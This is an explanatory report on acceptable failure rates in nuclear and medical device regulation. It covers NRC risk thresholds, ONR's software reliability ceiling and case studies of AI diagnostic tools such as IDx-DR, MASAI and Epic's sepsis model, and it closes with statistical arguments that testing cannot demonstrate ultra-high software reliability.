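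The second reform, still a proposal in the summer, would let operators use risk figures to show that a change to a plant has only a minimal effect on safety. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, gives the thresholds. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the frequency of large early releases, and the plant's totals would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ respectively. The old benchmarks would become limits, at least for this test. Two hundred changes of the maximum size would add up to the entire core damage limit.

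Draft guidance for the same rule would also let designers set aside most initiating events expected less than once in a million reactor-years. The committee broadly supported the proposal but warned that rewriting so much so quickly could leave contradictions, and that removing detailed rules could create new weaknesses. In the NRC's press release, the chairman said the aim was to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), slides from August, gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule. In November the NRC also limited the advisory committee's own reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

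### What the accident record shows

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Three well-known accidents destroyed five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Fuel also melted on a smaller scale at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

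| What is counted | Events | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents that destroyed a core | 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Reactors whose cores those accidents destroyed | 5 | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same five reactors plus the three smaller melts | 8 | 20,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island alone, against US experience | 1 | 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

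All four rates are above 10⁻⁴, but with so few events this is weak evidence that the true rate is too. If the true rate were 10⁻⁴, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. The 1975 study's estimate of one in 20,000 fits the record less well. At that rate we would expect one accident, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

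Counting the five reactors that melted down instead of the three accidents makes 10⁻⁴ look much less plausible, because the chance of five or more meltdowns at that rate is only about 5%. But that calculation assumes that reactors fail independently, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The number of accidents is therefore the better count for testing the estimate, although the number of reactors is still the relevant one for predicting how many will be lost.

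The record looks worse for large releases, relative to their limit. The containment at Three Mile Island held in nearly all of the radioactive material, while Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts. At Fukushima the largest releases came after the authorities had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave, so it is arguable whether they were "early". Counting only Chernobyl gives a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the US limit, and counting Fukushima as well gives 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit.

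Defenders of modern plants reply that this average mixes very different reactors. The Chernobyl reactor's power could surge when its cooling water boiled away, and the reactor had no full containment building. US regulators would not have licensed it. Operators around the world changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and their flood defences and backup power after Fukushima.

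These are good reasons to expect newer plants to do better than the average, but they do not establish how much better. Anyone who removes Chernobyl from the count should also remove the years that similar reactors ran without an accident. Analysts also risk excusing each accident once they know its cause. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the state of the reactor. At Fukushima, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. Both accidents revealed weaknesses in what people had assumed beforehand, and a new design can share those weaknesses even if it uses none of the old hardware.

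Reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since the Fukushima accident in 2011 without another core damage accident. The chance of that is about 55% if the true rate is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and about 22% if it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so this record also does not settle which rate is closer to the truth.

### The British ceiling for software

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down when they move outside safe limits. When a computer does this job, its software can have systematic faults.

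*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, gives 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest probability of failure that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. That is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508.

The US core damage limit is also 10⁻⁴, but this is a coincidence, since that limit is per reactor-year rather than per demand. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and only one computer can provide it, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand means one unprotected emergency every 10,000 years on average. If every such emergency damaged the core, the computer's failures alone would use up the entire US limit.

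The ceiling is also hard to reach. ONR's starting point for a computer-based system is a failure probability of about 0.3 per demand, which is hardly any credit at all. To claim something better, the operator needs two separate bodies of evidence:

- **Production excellence.** The developers followed suitable standards from the first specification to the installed system, and checked the result of each phase against what the previous phase required.
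- **Independent confidence-building.** A team with no ties to the supplier examined the finished software, preferably by different methods.

If the independent team finds many faults, that casts doubt on the production process too. ONR strongly recommends statistical testing, which subjects the system to many realistic demands, but it wants the main argument to rest on analysis of the software and how people built it. It also warns inspectors about operators who combine small claims for several minor computer systems. Such systems may together reduce the estimated risk from a given fault by only about a factor of ten, because the same software error could affect more than one of them.

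For the most important safety functions, ONR expects a non-computer system alongside the computer. The case for this goes back at least to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the final report of a study group that advised the British nuclear regulator. The group held that even quite small programs must be assumed to contain design faults, and that safety cases should depend on no more than the modest reliability that software can be shown to have. It also rejected the approach of writing two different programs, claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for each and multiplying to get 10⁻⁸. It concluded that such claims "are not believable", because no one can show that the two programs fail independently. The teams writing them may misread the same specification or find the same situation difficult.

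The expectation has changed reactor designs. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators objected to the control systems of the EPR, a large French-designed reactor, because its safety computers and ordinary control computers were too interconnected. The designers added a backup safety system without computers to the British version.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, was the first British power station to rely on software for its main reactor protection. The primary protection system is a set of computers in four separate channels, running roughly 100,000 lines of code, and it covers both frequent and rarer kinds of fault. The secondary system uses hard-wired magnetic logic with no software and covers only the more frequent kinds.

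The owner, Nuclear Electric, first claimed that the primary system would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. To support this claim, independent analysts examined the source code with mathematical tools, and others checked that the machine code running on the processors matched the source code. Nuclear Electric also ran statistical tests, in which engineers simulate a random reactor fault, feed the resulting sensor readings to the system and check that it triggers a shutdown in time.

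By the usual statistics, about 46,000 such tests without a failure would have supported the original claim with 99% confidence. The regulator finally accepted a claim ten times weaker, one in 1,000, which requires about 4,600 such tests.

The station could accept the weaker figure because the software had a backup system that contained no code. Suppose a fault occurs once a year, each system fails to respond to one demand in 1,000, and the two fail independently. Both would then fail to respond to the fault about once in a million years. For a fault expected only once in 1,000 years, the primary system alone would achieve the same rate. Independence is easier to defend here than for two programs, because the backup cannot contain a coding error, but both systems could still be designed around the same mistaken understanding of how the reactor behaves.

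The experience was demanding enough that Littlewood and colleagues urged the organisations involved to write it down while people still remembered it.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024 ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person, and to be more careful as either increases, but the paper sets no permitted failure rate. They expect developers to begin with established nuclear engineering practice and to check the system throughout its life, because its performance may change.

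The early uses are at the safe end of that scale. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, introduced a generative AI tool in 2024 to help staff search its documents. A wrong answer wastes time or misleads someone who can still check the original document.

The reliability of a neural network inside a protection system would be much harder to justify. The network is software, so ONR's ceiling of 10⁻⁴ per demand would presumably apply, but its claimed failure probability might not get far below the starting figure of 0.3. As in aviation, developers cannot trace a network's learned values to written requirements, so much of the evidence for production excellence would be missing. Statistical testing would still be possible, but ONR wants it to support the main argument, not replace it. ONR accepts that better techniques could one day justify a figure below 10⁻⁴, and it has scheduled its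 next major review of the guide for December 2026.

In its August slides, the NRC asked the public whether the risk test for plant changes proposed in the American reforms would work at facilities with digital systems. An operator can recalculate the core damage frequency for a new pump but has no credible failure rate to enter for a new version of a program or a retrained neural network.

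## Why medical devices are judged by benefit and risk instead of a fixed failure rate

Medical device regulators in the United States and the European Union accept a device if they judge that its expected benefits outweigh its remaining risks. They set no general limit on how often a device may fail, so devices have no counterpart to aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or the US nuclear benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

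Judging devices by benefit and risk can permit very high risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives a hypothetical example in *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019). An implant treats a severe chronic disease in people for whom every other treatment has failed. About 75% of them benefit substantially, but 1% die from the surgery. The FDA would probably approve the implant, whereas no aviation regulator would accept a 1% chance of death on each flight.

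### Why one limit would not suit every device

Going without a medical device can be dangerous because patients are already ill, whereas airline passengers are mostly healthy and can fly on an older airliner if a regulator rejects a new one. Suppose a disease kills 100 of every 1,000 patients within a year. An implant kills 10 of the 1,000 during surgery and halves the death rate among the rest, so about 60 die in total instead of 100. A limit of one death per 1,000 operations would keep the implant off the market, and about 40 more of every 1,000 patients would die.

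BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* points out that people undergoing diagnosis or treatment need protection from anything that could harm their health further. Their vulnerability is therefore a reason to design devices carefully, as well as a reason not to set a fixed limit.

Medical devices include bandages, pacemakers, scanners and some software, and their failures differ in kind and severity. A failed bandage is a nuisance, but a failed pacemaker can kill. A scanner can work perfectly while the software that interprets its images gives the wrong answer. The FDA counts harmful events per patient or per unit of time, depending on the device.

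The acceptable risk of a device can change even if the device stays the same. The FDA warns that an earlier judgment of benefit and risk may no longer hold once other treatments exist. If a new pill worked as well as the hypothetical implant, a 1% risk of death from surgery would be hard to justify.

Some narrow hazards do have a numerical limit. For most devices sold as sterile, standards allow at most a one-in-a-million chance that a living microbe remains on an item. Manufacturers cannot confirm this by testing millions of items, so they measure how quickly microbes die early in treatment and extrapolate. This works because heat or radiation kills a roughly constant fraction of the remaining microbes in each interval. If each minute of treatment kills 90% of those remaining and an item starts with 100, the expected number of survivors is one after two minutes and one-millionth after eight.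 A common limit is practical here because the hazard is much the same on a scalpel as on a catheter, and longer treatment rarely makes either less useful.

### How manufacturers assess risk under ISO 14971

Manufacturers still estimate probabilities. The main standard for doing so is ISO 14971, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in its current form in 2019 and confirmed in March 2025. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (Medical Device HQ, *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*).

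An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein, shows how the process works:

1. **Identify the hazards.** The pump could deliver too much of the drug, for example because a valve sticks.
2. **Estimate the probability of harm.** Suppose an overdose occurs in one treatment in 10,000, and one overdose in 20 seriously harms the patient before a nurse notices. The probability of serious harm is then five in a million treatments.
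3. **Grade the severity.** The scale might run from brief discomfort to death.
4. **Compare the risk with the acceptance criteria.** Many manufacturers use a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other.
5. **Control the risk.** The manufacturer should try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. A separate sensor that stops the pump in 90% of overdoses would cut the probability of serious harm to five in 10 million.
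6. **Judge the remaining risk.** The sensor may create a new hazard by stopping the pump when the patient needs the drug. If a risk still fails the criteria, the manufacturer can argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.
7. **Judge all the remaining risks together.** The manufacturer weighs the total against the benefits, then monitors the device after it goes on sale.

Under ISO 14971, medical device manufacturers set their own limits for acceptable risk, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the limit for each class of failure. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a manufacturer's senior managers must set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, drawing on regulations and relevant standards. Two companies could therefore accept different levels of risk for the same harm.

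The grids are also coarse. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, writes that each probability band usually spans a factor of 100, for example from one in a million to one in 10,000. Manufacturers therefore don't need precise estimates, but a harm could become 50 times more likely without leaving its band.

### The American and European tests

US law requires the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". The FDA's guidance applies this test to high-risk devices, which need premarket approval, and to new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices, which can use a route called De Novo.

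Reviewers ask what the device does for patients, how much it helps, how likely a patient is to benefit and how long the effect lasts. They also consider how severe, frequent and lasting the harms are, including harm from the procedure. A diagnostic device can also harm people through wrong results, since a false positive may lead to unnecessary treatment and a false negative may leave a disease untreated.

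Reviewers also consider how good the evidence is, what else could help the patient, and whether training or warnings would reduce the risk. They may also consider surveys of the risks patients would accept. The guidance gives no formula for combining these factors. The closest it comes to an absolute limit is a risk that no reasonable patient would accept for the probable benefit.

The hypothetical implant shows how much uncertainty the FDA may tolerate. The trial ran for only a year, so no one knows how long the benefit lasts, and the surgery itself might account for some of the improvement. The FDA would probably still approve the implant because the symptoms are severe, patients have few alternatives and most say they would take the risk. It could limit the danger by allowing only specially trained surgeons to operate.

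EU law also requires that a device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits. Manufacturers must also reduce risks "as far as possible", which the law defines as reducing them as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a defibrillator could avoid nearly all unnecessary shocks by waiting longer before it acts, but more people in cardiac arrest would then die, so the law does not require that change. It would require a change that prevented unnecessary shocks without making patients worse off, even if the defibrillator already did far more good than harm. Under a fixed limit on failures, a manufacturer could stop improving the device once it met the limit.

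### Why the software standard assumes that software will fail

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing medical device software. Its 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of any software malfunction that could create a hazard, because experts had not agreed on how to calculate the probability with traditional statistics. Nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty, since software faults are systematic.

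Taken literally, the rule caused problems for software-only products. If a program that recommends drug doses is assumed to be certain to give a wrong dose, its calculated risk will almost always be unacceptable. A member of the standards group told the Johner Institute that the group had never meant the assumption to apply to the whole risk analysis.

A 2015 amendment made the intention clear. Manufacturers must still assume that the software will fail, but only when they assign its safety class. There are three classes:

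- **A:** a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of harm.
- **B:** a failure could cause an injury that is not serious.
- **C:** a failure could cause death or serious injury.

Class C requires the most thorough development and checking. A manufacturer cannot justify a lower class by claiming that the software is unlikely to fail, but may be able to justify one by adding protection outside the software. For example, if a mechanical valve prevents an infusion pump from delivering a dangerous dose, the pump's software may qualify for a lower class.

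Elsewhere in the risk analysis, manufacturers may use lower probabilities. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, suggests as a rule of thumb that new software should fail in no more than one use in 100 if it is well developed and thoroughly tested, and proven software in no more than one in 1,000. Both figures are much weaker than the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands that British nuclear inspectors apply to a single computer-based safety system.

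The 2015 version of the standard is still current. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee revising it had received almost 1,500 comments on its first draft and might not publish the second edition until 2029.

### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the result. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels that can cause blindness. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

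In the main trial, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Practice staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images, and expert readers graded these without seeing the AI's result. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from accessing it.

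The investigators discussed the performance goals with the FDA in advance. The goals were a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
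| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and missed 25. The statistical test was easier to pass than the goals, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The measured sensitivity exceeded 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 82%. Forty participants had no completed expert grading, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

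An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, so the share of missed cases was about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a tougher comparison, because the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's.

A system that misses about one case in eight may still be good enough to work alone. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. More than half of people with diabetes also do not have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

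Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have diabetic eye disease. If half of the 1,000 see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 73 people get a diagnosis. If all 1,000 have an AI test during an ordinary visit to the doctor, about 174 get a diagnosis and about 74 others are referred unnecessarily. Most of the gain comes from testing more people. The calculation assumes that every practice offers the test and that everyone accepts it, and the trial did not measure either. Some support comes from a later randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

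The mistakes were also mostly ones that do less harm. The system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The next test, if there is one, may still catch a milder case that the system missed. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker accepts legal liability for the diagnoses and now reports that over 1,000 clinics use the system.

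### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with the country's usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decisions.

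*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and followed them for two years. The main outcome was how many women had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These are either cancers that the radiologists missed or cancers that grew quickly after the screening.

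| Result | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI than without it, or about one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women. This margin is the trial's nearest equivalent to a permitted failure rate, and it is relative to current practice, much as developers compare driverless cars with human drivers.

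The AI group narrowly passed. Its interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial ruled out a 20% increase but did not establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the raw counts (82 against 93), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

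The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Including interval cancers, the totals were 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra 65 were probably cancers that standard screening would have found later or that would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity but does not help the patient. Later screening rounds could show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

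The easiest benefit to establish is the saving in labour. AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and breast radiologists are in short supply. In a benefit–risk judgment, that saving can justify a device that finds cancer no better than current practice does.

The result may not transfer to other software or other countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found that accuracy varied widely between settings and that the evidence did not support replacing radiologists altogether.

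### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The FDA did not authorise any AI tool for sepsis until 2024, so Epic's model had not been through a benefit–risk review.

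In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

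The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, and only about 12% of them had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from differing definitions of success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores produced after treatment had started. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

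Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version outperformed the first at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

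False alarms remain a problem because sepsis is uncommon. At the University of Michigan, about 4% of the patients in the study developed it. With the alert level set to catch 60% of these patients, the model also flagged about 17% of the others. In a group of 1,000 patients, that means about 25 correct alerts and 160 false ones.

The right alert level also depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set it at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the clinical criteria before a blood count was available.

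Reported accuracy also depends heavily on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted every prediction. Counting every prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the per-prediction figure.

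Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's effect on deaths, which would be the most important information for a benefit–risk judgment.

### Updating a model after approval

IDx-DR's software stayed fixed throughout its trial, but developers often want to retrain a model with new data, and such updates can do harm. IEC (2015) notes in the introduction to its software standard that many incidents come from servicing and maintenance, including inappropriate updates.

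The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it describes in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. As Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, it has three parts:

- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
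- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without submitting a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For example, a plan for an eye-screening system might cover retraining it for a new camera but not using it to diagnose a different disease.

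A poorly designed test can let a device get worse as it is updated. Suppose a plan accepts a new version if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this, but the test must also include enough patients. With 198 diseased patients, as in the IDx-DR trial, the estimate of sensitivity has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the test could easily miss a two-point fall. More generally, when any system changes, a failure probability estimated before the change may no longer apply.

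### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot program in Utah relaxes human checks as experience with the system grows. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

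| Patients | Physician's role |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | checks a weekly sample |

These numbers are too small to establish a low error rate. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. This schedule may be reasonable for a skin cream, where most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, but it would be reckless for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

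### Is the evidence strong enough?

The measured error rates in these cases range from a few per cent to well over half:

| System | Cases missed | People without the disease flagged | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR | 13% | 9% | ophthalmologists missed 27–67% of cases in earlier studies |
| Radiologists with AI in MASAI | 20% | 1.5% | radiologists without AI missed 26% |
| Epic model, first version, at Michigan | 67% | 17% | no comparison with unaided doctors on the same measure |
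| Epic model, second version, at four health systems | 40%, by choice of alert level | 4–17% | less accurate first version |

Error rates of 13% and 20% are defensible because the alternatives appear worse. The case is stronger for MASAI than for IDx-DR because the MASAI trial also measured the alternative. At Michigan, the first version of the Epic model showed one kind of added value by flagging 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, who had not received antibiotics in time.

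Critics object that many devices reach patients without evidence as good as MASAI's. Most AI devices in the United States go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The National Law Review notes that the FDA's benefit–risk guidance does not cover this route. A device authorised through De Novo, such as IDx-DR, can serve as the point of comparison for later products.

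Recalls give some support to the critics. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of the 950 AI devices examined. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The researchers worried that many AI devices had entered the market with little or no testing on patients.

However, recall counts are a crude measure of harm. The FDA counts a software correction as a recall even if the device stays in use, and 890 of the 950 devices had no recall. An early recall may also mean someone found a fault quickly.

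The FDA defends accepting some uncertainty by arguing that delay can harm patients. It may accept weaker evidence for a new technology when patients have few alternatives, because they could benefit now and later versions may be better. It can also require further studies after approval. This argument is strong when the disease is serious and someone carries out the studies. It is much weaker for a product that competes with an adequate treatment, or for one like the first Epic model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted before outside researchers published a test of how well it worked.

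## The NASA argument that testing cannot show a one-in-a-billion failure rate

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no one can test software long enough to show that it meets aviation's strictest failure-rate limits. Their example is a flight-control program that reads its inputs and computes an answer ten times a second. Software faults are systematic, so the only randomness in when the program fails comes from which inputs it receives.

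### How long the test would take

Suppose the program may have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's figure for a catastrophic failure condition. A program that just met this limit would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it failed. Testing many copies at once, each on different inputs, shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
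| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, one failure is weak evidence. Suppose the testers want to detect a program that fails at ten times the acceptable rate, while wrongly rejecting an acceptable program only 5% of the time. If they stop at the first failure, the bad program passes more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

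At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight involves 360,000 inputs, so the permitted failure probability is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three lets testers say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3% bound for Utah's first 100 acne patients comes from this rule.

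For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to fly that many. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developers then change the program, the count should, strictly speaking, start again.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that such calculations also assume that the tests represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

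### Why a record of fixed bugs does not help

Developers usually fix each bug they find and test again. A statistician can fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of them improved as follows:

| Fixes so far | Average number of inputs per failure |
| --- | --- |
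| 1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 384 |
| 4 | 475 |
| 5 | 850 |
| 6 | 1,306 |

They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure probabilities, thereby assuming that each fix divides the failure probability by about four. On that assumption, the program's failure probability would fall to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

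The fitted line is probably too optimistic. Between the third and sixth fixes, the failure probability fell by a factor of 3.4, whereas the line implies a factor of about 70. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

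### How much prior evidence can contribute

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to reach the same conclusion as the NASA researchers. In this approach, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. An assessor who starts with no view and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it even odds of running a billion hours without failing, the assessor would first need to see it do so for a billion hours.

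A stronger starting belief needs a basis, such as the developers' record. If a method has met its reliability target in all n projects that used it, and the assessor had no earlier view of it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. For targets near 10⁻⁹, no one is likely to know whether the earlier projects succeeded.

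Researchers later developed a more careful way to use such beliefs, called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor can rarely say how likely every possible failure rate is, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 10⁻¹¹ per hour". The method fills in everything else as pessimistically as that statement allows. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and let p be the weaker limit to be shown. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, derive a result that, after n hours without a failure, becomes

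confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise just above p, where an unacceptable program is hardest to detect. For a goal of 10⁻¹¹ per hour and a limit of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives these testing times:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in the limit |
| --- | --- |
| none stated (rule of three) | 3.0 billion |
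| 10% | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 0.75 billion |
| 95% | 0 |

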